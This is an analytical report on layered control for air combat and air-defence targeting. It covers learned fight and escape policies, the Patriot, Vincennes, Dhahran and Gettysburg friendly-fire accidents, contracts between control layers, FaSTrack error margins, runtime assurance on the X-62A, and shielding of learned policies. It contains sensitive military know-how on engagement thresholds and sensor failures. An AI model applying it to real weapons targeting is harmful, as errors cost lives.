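Freezing a low-level policy preserves its flaws as well as its skills. In the May 2025 paper, Selmonaj and colleagues noticed aircraft fleeing under the "fight" policy, and sometimes leaving the map, when they greatly outnumbered their opponents. The researchers suspect that the policy was trained too little on such uneven fights. The commander can learn that "fight" works badly in those situations, but it cannot correct the policy, and its only alternative is "escape".

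Friendly fire is a more serious case. Selmonaj and colleagues already penalised an aircraft for shooting down one of its own side, and they tried also penalising the aircraft that was shot down. Friendly kills fell but draws increased, so they dropped the added penalty and concluded that accepting some friendly fire improved combat performance. They then left friendly kills out of the commander's reward. The frozen policy therefore still allows some friendly fire, and the commander's reward does not directly discourage orders that make it more likely.

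The high level can also give an order that the low level cannot carry out. In the options framework, the initiation set can exclude impossible choices, but designers often leave every choice open and rely on training. The May 2025 commander can order an attack on an aircraft that is already down, and a small penalty trains it not to. Removing the choice with an action mask, as Palmas did, would be more reliable. Difficult orders are harder to rule out than impossible ones. Against the strongest fight policy, the "escape" policy got every aircraft away in only a little over half of the fights with up to three aircraft on each side.

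*Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024), a dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives the clearest measurement of how much a low level can hold back the levels above it. Black built a three-level system for a simple land wargame. A commander assigns areas to managers, who assign objectives to operators, who move the units. At each level, a program predicts which of several scripted or trained models will score best and uses that one. Against an opponent run by a simple script, the full system averaged −949 points over 10,000 games. The same script averaged 94 against that opponent when it controlled all the units in place of the system.

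Black then replaced parts of the system, including the operators.

| Commander and manager | Average with mixed operators | Average with scripted operators |
|---|---|---|
| Both scripted to prioritise cities | −908 | −9 |
| Both scripted with balanced aims | −921 | −152 |
| Balanced commander, mixed manager | −916 | −278 |

With the mixed operators, the score stayed near −900 no matter what was placed above them in the hierarchy. Replacing only the operators raised it by 638 to 899 points. The mixed operators were therefore the weakest part of the system, even though Black had found in an earlier experiment without the hierarchy that a mixture of models chosen in this way beat each of its members. Black acknowledges that the parts were tuned separately and not retuned together, and also suspects that the training games differed too much from the final ones. The experiment does not distinguish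 between these explanations.

### Why a change to one layer requires new tests of both

If engineers replace or retrain one layer, earlier test results for the pair no longer apply, even if the new layer scores better when tested alone. Suppose an update raises an attack policy's overall win rate from 60% to 65% but lowers its win rate at low altitude from 55% to 30%. The commander, which was trained with the old version, keeps ordering attacks at low altitude.

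Changing only the commander is not safe either, even though every low-level policy stays the same. A new commander may start a policy in situations in which that policy was never tested, such as halfway through another policy's turn. Pope and colleagues trained each low-level policy to stay above the minimum altitude, but they also added an altitude penalty to the selector's reward, because switching between policies could bring the aircraft too low even when each policy avoided the ground on its own. Their results don't show how large this danger was. A selector trained without the penalty lost three of 300 test fights by flying too low, and selectors trained with it lost between zero and seven.

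Overall scores can hide the effect of a change. Pope and colleagues built two versions that both included a policy for staying behind the opponent. The only difference was that one added an aggressive shooter and the other a cautious one. They tested both in 100 fights against each of three opponents.

| Opponent | Wins minus losses with aggressive shooter | Wins minus losses with cautious shooter |
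|---|---|---|
| Early version of the agent | 23 | 42 |
| Cautious shooter alone | 13 | 13 |
| Aggressive shooter alone | 27 | 12 |
| Total | 63 | 67 |

The two versions have almost the same total, but one did much better against the first opponent and the other against the last. An engineer who looked only at the totals would have no reason to check for this difference. With only 100 fights each, chance could explain part of it.

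The system's behavior can change even when neither network does. Pope and colleagues ran identical networks on a different type of graphics processor and got outputs that differed by about one part in a million. At 50 actions a second, these differences built up until the aircraft flew a different path, sometimes different enough to turn a win into a loss. They suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently, and retrained the policies with rounded inputs and outputs to make them less sensitive. A test record should therefore identify the hardware as well as the version of each layer.

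Repeating every test takes a lot of time and resources, and so does retraining. Pope and colleagues needed up to a week to train a selector and up to a month to train a low-level policy, so a team that improves the low level will be tempted to keep the old selector. Real aircraft add more stages of testing. DARPA's follow-on programme used a digital test environment, a modified aircraft called the X-62A VISTA, and uncrewed flights for final validation, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

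Engineers can run a fixed set of simulated fights after every change as a quick first check. Pope and colleagues used 25 fights against each of five opponents to choose between versions of their agent. A set of that size would catch a large drop in performance but could easily miss a rare failure. If a new pairing caused a crash in one fight out of 100, there would be a 28% chance of seeing no crash in all 125 fights. To bring that chance below 5%, the engineers would need to run about 300 fights each time.

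## How errors pass between the layers: four accidents

When the two layers are tested together, they usually receive correct data. In four accidents involving US air defences, the people or computers choosing targets had wrong or missing data, and three of these accidents killed a total of 321 people. Official investigators also found failures of training and command, so the accidents help to show how much a bad interface between the layers can explain.

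Four kinds of data have to be right when an order to engage passes from target selection to interception control.

| Data | What it has to establish | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | What the object is and whose it is | The system records an airliner as a fighter |
| Label | Which object each report or order refers to | A crew reads out another aircraft's altitude |
| Time | When a sensor made each measurement | The radar looks where the missile no longer is |
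| Equipment health | Which sensors, links and weapons are working | A crew treats silence from broken IFF equipment as a sign of an enemy |

Most of these data come from the sensors. The target-selection layer uses them to choose a target and then passes many of them down with the order to fire, so a single error can affect both layers.

### Why good aim cannot correct a wrong identity

The control layer can correct some errors in a target's position. If a track is off by 50 metres, a missile with its own seeker may still find the object near the predicted point and steer towards it. But the control layer cannot correct a misidentified target, because a guidance law works from position and velocity, and a friendly jet and a hostile missile on the same path produce the same steering commands.

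A short calculation makes the same point. Let $q$ be the probability that an object is hostile and $p$ the kill probability. Destroying a hostile object saves $V$, and destroying a friendly one costs $F$. Ignoring the cost of ammunition, the expected benefit of firing is

$$p\,\big[\,qV-(1-q)F\,\big]$$

Firing is worthwhile only if the part in brackets is positive, which requires $q > F/(V+F)$. If $V$ is 10 and $F$ is 40, the defender should be more than 80% sure that the object is hostile. The kill probability doesn't affect this threshold. But if the defender is only 60% sure and fires anyway, a better weapon increases the expected loss, from 5 at a kill probability of 0.5 to 9 at 0.9.

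The basic assignment formula has no $F$. It treats every track on its list as hostile, so somebody has to remove the friendly ones before the calculation starts.

### Friendly aircraft classified as missiles: Patriot, 2003

Patriot's main role in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, but it was not assigned to engage aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. But Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

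In the first accident, on 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, based on criteria that included its flight path and the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were broad because they had to cover missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards the base. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. The board thought the software might have reclassified the track if they had waited.

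The correct identity could have reached the battery in three ways, and each failed for a different reason:

- Mode 4 is an encrypted form of IFF. The battery's equipment was working, but the Tornado did not answer. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had failed, most likely because of a loss of power that the cockpit might not have displayed.
- Mode 1 is an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The battery had not loaded the codes for it.
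- Battalion headquarters had a wider picture of the aircraft in the area. The battery's communications kit was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio, through another battery.

The missing reply could therefore have meant a hostile missile, a broken transponder or a code that nobody had loaded. The software could not tell these apart, and in all three cases the lack of a reply made the object look more like a missile. The misidentification began with missing information about whether the equipment was working.

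*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory study (Hawley, 2007), reports that the second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which the software classified as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board says investigators often lacked the data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

The mistake was rare relative to the number of friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, and Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft about once in every 20,000. Yet Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, of which two, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The two rates differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. With only nine real missiles to engage, Patriot would have had to make this mistake less than once in 450,000 flights to keep friendly aircraft below 1% of its engagements.

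The Defense Science Board lists three shortfalls without saying how much each contributed. First, Mode 4 "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Second, the air-defence systems did not share a common picture, which left a Patriot battery "very much alone". Third, Patriot operated largely automatically and its crews had learned to trust the software. This suits a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft. The first two shortfalls are interface faults, and the third concerns design and training.

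The Royal Air Force board's eight contributing factors also included the rules of engagement, the battery crew's training and the routes aircraft had to fly. The crew had practised against generic threats, not those present in Iraq, and had no training in recognising false alarms. The board did not list fatigue as a contributing factor and found no fault with the crew.

Hawley places more weight on decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully fix the problem, and the finding did not reach operator training or procedures. The crews therefore received a classification without knowing how often it was wrong. The display showed "missile" in both easy and doubtful cases, so they had no reason to use their minute differently when the case was doubtful. Hawley's explanation is the most convincing of the three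 because it accounts for both shootdowns, whereas the Tornado's broken transponder accounts for only one.

### Another aircraft's data: USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes later, the ship shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

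The ship's captain, William Rogers, fired after his crew gave him two false reports, that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter and that it was descending towards the ship. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reports that the ship's own recordings show an aircraft climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor and giving a civilian IFF reply.

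The false identity probably began with a real signal from a different aircraft. The IFF operator on Vincennes had set the *range gate*, the distance at which the equipment checks for replies, around Bandar Abbas, and the gate did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away. The equipment then picked up a reply in a military mode, with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Investigators could not verify its source, but one reviewer thought it plausible that it came from a military aircraft on the ground. The military signal never came back, and the civilian one continued, but the crew had already entered the track as an F-14. Only one officer suggested that it might be an airliner.

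If that explanation is right, the IFF equipment worked and the reply was genuine, but the crew attached it to the wrong object, so a label fault led to an identity fault.

The false altitude is harder to explain. According to one account, the crew read out another aircraft's data because the computer had reused a *track number*, the number it gives each track. Cox (2018) presents this as fact in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history. Rogers asked about track 4474, meaning the airliner. By then the computer had matched the airliner to a track from a nearby frigate, USS Sides, and was using the frigate's number, 4131. It had given 4474 to a US Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman towards a carrier. The reply that 4474 was descending at 450 knots was therefore true of the jet but not of the airliner.

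The official report gives this account less support than Cox's wording suggests. According to its summary, the airliner received the number 4131 within seconds of Vincennes's radar first detecting it. Unless the summary simplifies what happened, the crew would have had almost no time to learn a different number. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that investigators had been unable to reconcile the reports of descent with the recordings. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper written more than five years later, examines the swapped numbers as "one possible explanation".

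A swapped number would also have to explain more than one wrong report. The tactical information coordinator, the sailor who kept the air picture up to date, testified that he reported a falling altitude at 11 nautical miles, possibly at ten, and again at nine. Three others in the control room supported this, though perhaps not independently. A single query with the wrong number could have started the mistake, but for the later reports the crew would have had to either make more wrong queries or stop checking. The swapped-number explanation is plausible but unproven. The ship's recordings captured the button presses at the main consoles, so they are the best evidence of which number the crew entered.

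General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation as head of US Central Command, preferred a psychological explanation. He wrote that the coordinator's display would have shown the altitude rising. Medical specialists had suggested that fatigue, combat and stress can lead people who expect an attack to reject information that does not fit. The officer advising Rogers on air threats then passed on the reports without checking the display in front of him. The large screen Rogers was watching could not show altitude in real time.

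Crowe and Crist both supported Rogers's decision to fire but weighed these errors differently. Crowe thought neither the F-14 label nor the reported descent was critical, because an aircraft with no confirmed identity, coming from a military airfield and ignoring warnings, would have looked threatening anyway, and Rogers had less than five minutes to decide while fighting a surface battle. Crowe also held Iran mainly responsible for starting that battle and allowing an airliner to fly into it. Crist wrote that the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". He also thought that a change of posts had put an inexperienced officer in charge of coordinating air defence and removed a double check.

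The frigate's experience supports Crist's view. Cox reports that David Carlson, the captain of Sides, also heard that the aircraft was an F-14. But his radar showed it climbing gradually, and Sides detected none of the radar signals an F-14 would give off, so he concluded that it was an airliner. The correct altitude therefore helped one captain identify the aircraft correctly, although his ship was not fighting the gunboats. Carlson did not pass on his conclusion, because he assumed that Vincennes had better information.

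Crowe wrote that Aegis, the ship's combat system, had performed as designed. The recordings show that its radar measured the airliner's climb correctly. But the design required an operator to move the IFF range gate by hand and kept altitude off the main screen. Crowe himself recommended redesigning the displays, which suggests that the system presented accurate data poorly.

### A clock error that grew with time: Dhahran, 1991

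On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery protecting the air base nearby did not fire at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

Patriot's radar first searched a wide area. When it detected something that resembled a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it should appear next. The radar system then processed signals only from a small area around that point, called a range gate. If the object appeared inside the gate, the system confirmed it as a Scud and could engage it.

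The computer counted time in tenths of a second since it was last switched on. To make its prediction, it converted this count to a number with a fractional part, using only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the conversion lost about a ten-millionth of a second for each tenth of a second counted. The loss was harmless at first but grew steadily.

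| Hours of continuous running | Error in calculated time | Shift in range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres |
| 48 | 0.1648 seconds | 330 metres |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

The shifts in GAO's table correspond to a target speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. At either speed, the Scud was far outside the gate. The Army expected tracking to fail once the gate had shifted by half its width, after about 20 hours. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so it had probably been unable to track a Scud for more than three days.

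At Dhahran, Patriot failed to recognize a missile, so the selection layer had no target to consider. The 2003 error was the opposite, since Patriot classified friendly aircraft as missiles. The Dhahran error passed between two functions within a single computer, which handles both tracking and guidance. The tracking function relied on a time that another function had calculated.

The battery also lacked data on its own condition. GAO mentions no alarm telling the crew that tracking had stopped working. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders chose not to use external ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli forces recorded data, and on 11 February they told the Army that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours.

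The Army had two weeks to act on this. On 16 February it released software that corrected the error, and on 21 February it warned Patriot units about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. Officials assumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target, because the Army had designed Patriot to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place. They did not use the Israeli data to calculate the limit, although the arithmetic was simple: a shift of 20% in eight hours reaches 50% in 20 hours. Switching the system off and on would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

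GAO identifies the software as the cause and does not blame the crew. Its account of the warning also suggests a command failure, because the Army had the information to set a safe limit and did not pass it on. A correct clock would have given the battery a chance to fire, though the interceptor could still have missed.

### A crew unaware of failed equipment: USS Gettysburg, 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets over the Red Sea on the night of 21–22 December 2024. The jets, both F/A-18 Super Hornets, were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman a few hours after US strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen. Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A missile destroyed the jet just after its two crew members ejected, and both survived. A second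 missile followed the other jet as it accelerated away, then passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

The missiles steered towards the objects the ship had selected, so nothing in these accounts suggests a fault in the control layer. The errors were in the data about identity and equipment.

Gettysburg's IFF had failed intermittently for weeks. Investigators quoted by TWZ said the display sometimes showed old data, did not show replies in the encrypted Mode 5, or did not match replies to tracks from other sources. The crew on duty did not know the system was not working. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the shift changed while the jets were returning and that the new operators saw the jets on their screens as unknown contacts.

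Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to exchange their positions, had also been unreliable. It failed at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9 p.m., according to Air Force Times, whose timeline uses Greenwich time. Gettysburg fired at 11:25 p.m., more than two hours after the link returned, but investigators still found a "false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly. The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. If so, an unknown object approaching the carrier was more likely to be a missile.

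Two other sensors were limited that night. Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead was having radar trouble.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three cruisers of this type, gave an unofficial account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* before the Navy published its investigation. He wrote that one operator did receive a positive IFF reply from the jet, that the ship then reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter, and that somebody marked the jet as an incoming missile when the radar found it again. If so, the correct identification stayed with the old track and did not transfer to the new one.

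Eyer also described a safeguard in the missile system, which automatically queries a target's IFF before launch and blocks the shot if it receives a friendly reply. The safeguard did not help, which Eyer attributes to Mode 5 replies getting stuck in the ship's command software. Position reports and messages from the electronic-warfare operators were also getting stuck there. On this account, the final check depended on the same faulty software as the decision it was supposed to check.

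The Navy's own explanation focuses more on people. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing factors: too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser (speaking up firmly when a colleague seems to be making a mistake), and a lack of cohesion across the group. The summary does not mention IFF.

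The full investigation covered the equipment, but it still held Gettysburg's captain responsible for a decision that was wrong given all the information available to him. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes its finding that people across the carrier's group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The investigation also found that "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced the crew's ability to understand what was happening.

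There is good evidence that training and command failed. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the officer monitoring the battle from the carrier gave no order to stop firing, although a voice on the radio had said, "Stop shooting at us."

But the Navy's short summary understates the equipment's role. A crew cannot easily question a missing IFF reply if it does not know that the IFF has failed. A senior officer told reporters that the IFF problem was not limited to cruisers, and another said that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting the combat system's faults. The people who could have corrected the mistake were mostly those with other sources of information, such as the staff on the carrier, and they did not intervene effectively.

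According to Air Force Times, the Navy redacted many of the investigation's conclusions before releasing the report, so the published version may not show how investigators weighed every cause.

### Which faults would carry over to a learned selector

None of these systems used a learned target selector. People chose or approved the targets with help from conventional software. The accidents show what kinds of wrong data a learned selector could receive, but not how it would have behaved.

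Faults in the sensors, clocks and links would carry over almost unchanged. If a broken transponder sends no IFF reply, neither a policy nor an exact solver has more information than the Patriot crew had in 2003. Better target selection, even by an exact solver, would not have helped at Dhahran either, because the Scud never became a confirmed target.

Small timing errors could matter in a simulation like Palmas's. The timing error at Dhahran was 0.34 seconds. If positions arrived that late, a drone flying at 30 metres a second would be about ten metres from where the policy located it, which is more than 13 times the typical position error for small drones in Palmas's training raids.

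Labeling errors could also send the gun to the wrong target. If the tracking program gave drone 7's number to another object after a policy like Palmas's had chosen that drone, the gun would turn towards the other object. The policy also uses each drone's recent positions, so a swapped number could make a drone appear to jump across the sky and distort its apparent speed. People might notice that such a jump is impossible, but a policy trained without any such jumps could respond in almost any way.

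A learned selector could make identity errors worse if the proportions of missiles and friendly aircraft in its training differed from those in combat. Suppose a combination of speed, height and missing IFF is 1,000 times as likely to come from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If the training simulation contained equal numbers of each, a policy that learned perfectly would treat such an object as 99.9% likely to be a missile. With 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, roughly the ratio in Iraq, the true probability would be 20%. The defender in the earlier example should be at least 80% sure before firing, so this policy would fire when it should not.

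An engineer could correct the assumed ratio with one multiplication if the system calculated the probability separately. Correcting it is much harder in a policy that outputs only a choice of target, because the network may have no single number that represents how likely an object is to be hostile. Palmas's training raids contained no friendly aircraft, which amounts to setting $F$ to zero.

Speed could also make matters worse. The Royal Air Force board thought that a short wait might have saved the Tornado. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off because his ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. The delay did not save the airliner, but it left more time for a correct report to arrive. A policy like Palmas's cannot hold fire, so it does not allow that extra time. It also has no input for a spoken warning, which was the clearest evidence available on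 the night of the Gettysburg shootdown.

Some human errors would probably become less common. On Vincennes, the radar had the correct altitude, but people reported the wrong one. A program that read the altitude directly from the right track would have registered the climb at every update, however stressed or tired the crew was. It could also have combined the climb with the air corridor and the civilian IFF reply. This advantage comes from reading the data automatically, not from learning. A simple rule that displayed "climbing" or "descending" next to each track would have provided much of the same benefit.

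Learning has a more specific advantage if engineers include faults in training. They could remove IFF replies at random, delay some measurements, swap some labels, and penalise the policy for hitting friendly objects. The policy might then learn that a missing reply is only weak evidence that an object is hostile when many transponders are failing. This requires inputs that distinguish "no reply" from "IFF not working". If both are encoded as zero, the policy can learn only an average response to the two.

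Training of this kind covers only faults that somebody thinks to simulate. Army officials assumed that no battery would run for days, so they would have had little reason to include a clock error that built up over 100 hours. But Patriot's misclassification problem had already appeared in tests, so engineers could have put it into a simulator before 2003.

An opponent can also cause the same faults on purpose, by making one object resemble another or by interfering with the data that establish identity, position or time. Training with random faults prepares the selector poorly for this, because an opponent can choose the fault it handles worst.

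## Checks at the interface and what they can catch

An automatic check between the layers can stop some bad orders before a weapon fires. It can confirm that a gun has time to turn, that a track is recent, or that the line of fire avoids a hospital. It usually cannot confirm that the target is hostile, because the control layer works with positions, speeds and the state of the weapon.

### A contract between the layers

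Engineers can write down what each layer may expect from the other as a *contract*. It has an assumption, which lists the inputs a component has to handle, and a guarantee, which describes what the component will then do. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (2026), a study of layered control, defines the relation as

$$w \in A \implies (w,x) \in G$$

Here $w$ is everything the component receives over time and $x$ is how its state changes. $A$ is the set of inputs the contract allows, and $G$ is the set of acceptable results. As long as the inputs stay within $A$, the result must be in $G$.

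A contract for one of Palmas's guns might allow the selector to choose only drones that are within 45 degrees of the gun's current aim and will stay at least 50 metres away, and require the selector to keep each order for one second. In return, the control layer guarantees that the gun will point at the drone's estimated position by the end of that second. The gun can turn fast enough to do this, at least horizontally. At 50 metres, the direction to a drone flying at 30 metres a second changes by at most 34 degrees a second. The gun turns at 90 degrees a second, so it closes a 45-degree gap in about 0.8 seconds even if the drone is moving away from its aim.

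If the selector selects a drone 60 degrees away, the contract guarantees nothing, even though the gun might get there only slightly late. A designer could widen the allowed angle, but could then only guarantee a slower response.

*A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (2024) introduced a theory for writing such contracts across a whole hierarchy of controllers. According to *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement*, one difficulty is that the layers run on different time scales. In the example, an order that changed every tenth of a second would break the contract even if every drone it named was within 45 degrees.

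### A margin for imperfect control

The gun's guarantee depends on a simple calculation. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) shows how to calculate a guaranteed limit on the error in advance for a vehicle with more complicated motion.

Their example is a small quadcopter flying between obstacles that it detects on the way. An accurate model has ten variables, which makes planning slow. The planner therefore treats the quadcopter as a point that can move at up to half a metre a second along each axis and change direction instantly. The real quadcopter has to tilt before it can accelerate, and wind pushes it, so it strays from the planned path.

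To find out how far it can stray, Herbert and colleagues treat the problem as a chase. The quadcopter pursues the planned point, while the point tries to escape and the wind blows in the worst possible direction. In simplified notation, the largest gap that can ever open up is

$$V(r)=\max_{\text{plan, wind}}\ \min_{\text{control}}\ \max_{t}\ \ell\big(r(t)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the quadcopter's starting position and motion relative to the planned point, and $\ell$ is the distance between them at time $t$. For a quadcopter that starts exactly on the plan, with wind of up to 0.1 metres a second, the largest calculated gap was 0.81 metres in each direction. The calculation assumes that the planner tries to escape the quadcopter. Real planners do not, so the actual gap should usually be smaller.

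During flight, the program enlarges every obstacle it detects by 0.81 metres and plans a simple path around the enlarged shapes. Any controller may fly the quadcopter while it is well inside the margin. If the quadcopter reaches the edge, a controller calculated in advance takes over and steers it back towards the plan. Each cycle took about 25 milliseconds on a desktop computer.

Adding the margin to the obstacles on both sides closes every gap narrower than 1.62 metres, including some that the quadcopter could have flown through. The sensor must also detect obstacles at least twice the margin plus one planning step ahead, or about 1.67 metres. The simulated sensor had a range of two metres.

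A target selector could use a time margin in the same way. If a gun might take up to 0.3 seconds longer to aim than a simple formula predicts, the selector would subtract 0.3 seconds from the time available for each shot.

But Herbert and colleagues tested only a simulated quadcopter among obstacles that did not move. The longer *FaSTrack* (2021) added more simulated vehicles and left sensing errors to future work. In air defence, objects move and sensors are often wrong, so the guarantee covers only the easier part of the problem.

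### Where the gap between layers comes from

Layered designs need margins because each layer ignores part of the problem. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) shows this by deriving the layers from one large problem of controlling a system so that it achieves the mission, obeys the laws of motion and stays within safety limits.

One method gives each layer its own copy of the planned movement and requires all the copies to match, which leaves the overall problem unchanged. It then drops most of these requirements so that each layer can solve its own smaller problem. Dropping each requirement saves computation but creates a place where the layers' copies can differ.

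In their version, the top layer chooses goals on the assumption that the layers below can carry out any plan. A selector that uses the same kill probability for every weapon and target makes the same assumption. The middle layer plans a path with a margin for error, and the bottom layer follows the path as closely as it can. In one example, a robot must stay within one unit of the centre of a square along each axis. If the bottom layer can keep the robot within 0.05 units of the planned path, the middle layer plans with a limit of 0.95 units.

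Designers can use the theory to locate the gaps, but not yet to choose the best interface. Matni and colleagues omit noise and modeling errors from their derivation. They describe how many layers a system should have and what information those layers should exchange as "a key open question."

### Bounds for learned controllers

The calculation behind FaSTrack quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Herbert and colleagues handled ten variables only by splitting the problem into three parts. In *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking*, Li, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) train neural networks to find a controller and an error bound together.

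One network steers the vehicle, and another assigns a number $V(e)$ to every possible tracking error $e$. This number is zero when there is no error and increases as the error grows. Training pushes the networks towards making $V(e)$ fall whenever it is 1 or more. If they meet this condition, an error that starts with $V(e)$ below 1 can never take it above 1, so the region where $V(e)$ is at most 1 is a guaranteed bound on the error.

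Training on examples cannot prove that the condition holds everywhere. Li and colleagues therefore use a solver to search for a counterexample, a combination of error, planned movement and disturbance that breaks the condition. If the solver finds one, they add it to the training data and retrain. If it finds none, the bound holds throughout the region searched, up to the solver's numerical precision.

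The published procedure also stops after a set number of rounds and returns the latest networks even if counterexamples remain. An engineer would need to know how a run ended, because the networks come with a guarantee only if no counterexamples remained. The experiments are numerical, so they do not show how well the bound would hold for a real vehicle that differs from the model.

### Runtime assurance on a fighter jet

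A guarantee calculated in advance can fail if the real system behaves differently from the model. *Runtime assurance* adds a check while the system is operating: a simple, trusted monitor overrides a complex controller that is about to break a stated limit. *GURU* (2026) traces the pattern to the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001. The cycle has four steps:

1. The monitor measures the system's state and predicts where it is heading.
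2. It compares the prediction with a limit, such as a minimum altitude.
3. If the margin is running out, a trusted backup controller takes over.
4. Once the main controller's commands are safe again, the monitor hands control back.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report tests of such a system on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. The flights took place in September 2024. The backup manoeuvre was a level turn through 180 degrees. The system, called Guardrails, kept predicting what would happen if the aircraft started that turn immediately, and calculated the smallest margin $h$ to any limit along the way. It then blended the pilot's command with the backup command:

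$$\text{command}=(1-\lambda)\times\text{pilot}+\lambda\times\text{backup},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,h)}$$

When the margin is zero, $\lambda$ is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant $\beta$ determines how fast the pilot regains control as the margin grows. If $\lambda$ is one-half at some margin, it is one-quarter at twice that margin and about a thousandth at ten times it.

The pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. In others, it had to stay out of a closed area or keep the load on the pilot between 0.2 and 4 g, where 1 g is normal gravity. Guardrails completed all 14 test points in five flights and kept the aircraft within the altitude limits and out of the closed area. In one flight, it stopped the pilot from turning towards the closed area, returned control when the pilot turned away, and intervened again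 about 30 seconds later.

The aircraft's load exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because Guardrails limited the load it commanded, and the actual load briefly overshot that command. Singletary and colleagues say a margin on the command could have prevented this. An interface check between a selector and a gun could have the same fault if it limited the orders but never measured the result.

The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. Giving the backup more control would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control.

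These tests are good evidence that runtime assurance can work on a fast aircraft with an uncooperative pilot. They are weak evidence about rare failures, because a system that failed 19% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding 14 times in a row. Every test also used a human pilot, although Singletary and colleagues designed the system to supervise learned controllers too.

### Shielding a learned policy

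*Shielding* applies the same idea to a learned policy's individual actions. A program examines each action before it takes effect, blocks any that would break a rule, and substitutes a safe one. Action masking, which Palmas used, removes bad options before the policy chooses.

A shield catches only the violations its rules describe. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated car that received faulty orders from its planner. Some orders made the car skip a checkpoint, some sent it into a restricted area, and others used too much of its fuel budget for it to finish. All of these failures could happen without a collision. The study tested each method on 108 simulated drives.

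| Check on the planner's orders | Missions completed | Faults detected | Drives entering a restricted area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Collision and road-safety checks (three versions) | 40–48% | 0% | 31–41% |
| Mission rules, present situation only | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Mission rules and driving safety, predicted ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The zeros in the second row are expected, because those checks had no information about checkpoints or restricted areas. In the third row, a check that looked only at the present situation detected 41% of the faults but led to no more completed missions than having no check, because it often intervened too late.

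Tsai and Hariri also tested the checks on a learned driving policy, without retraining it for the missions. The policy completed 28% of 36 drives on its own, 25% with a shield against unsafe driving, and 75% with the predictive mission check. A rule-based planner with the same mission check also completed 75%, so most of the success seems to have come from the check.

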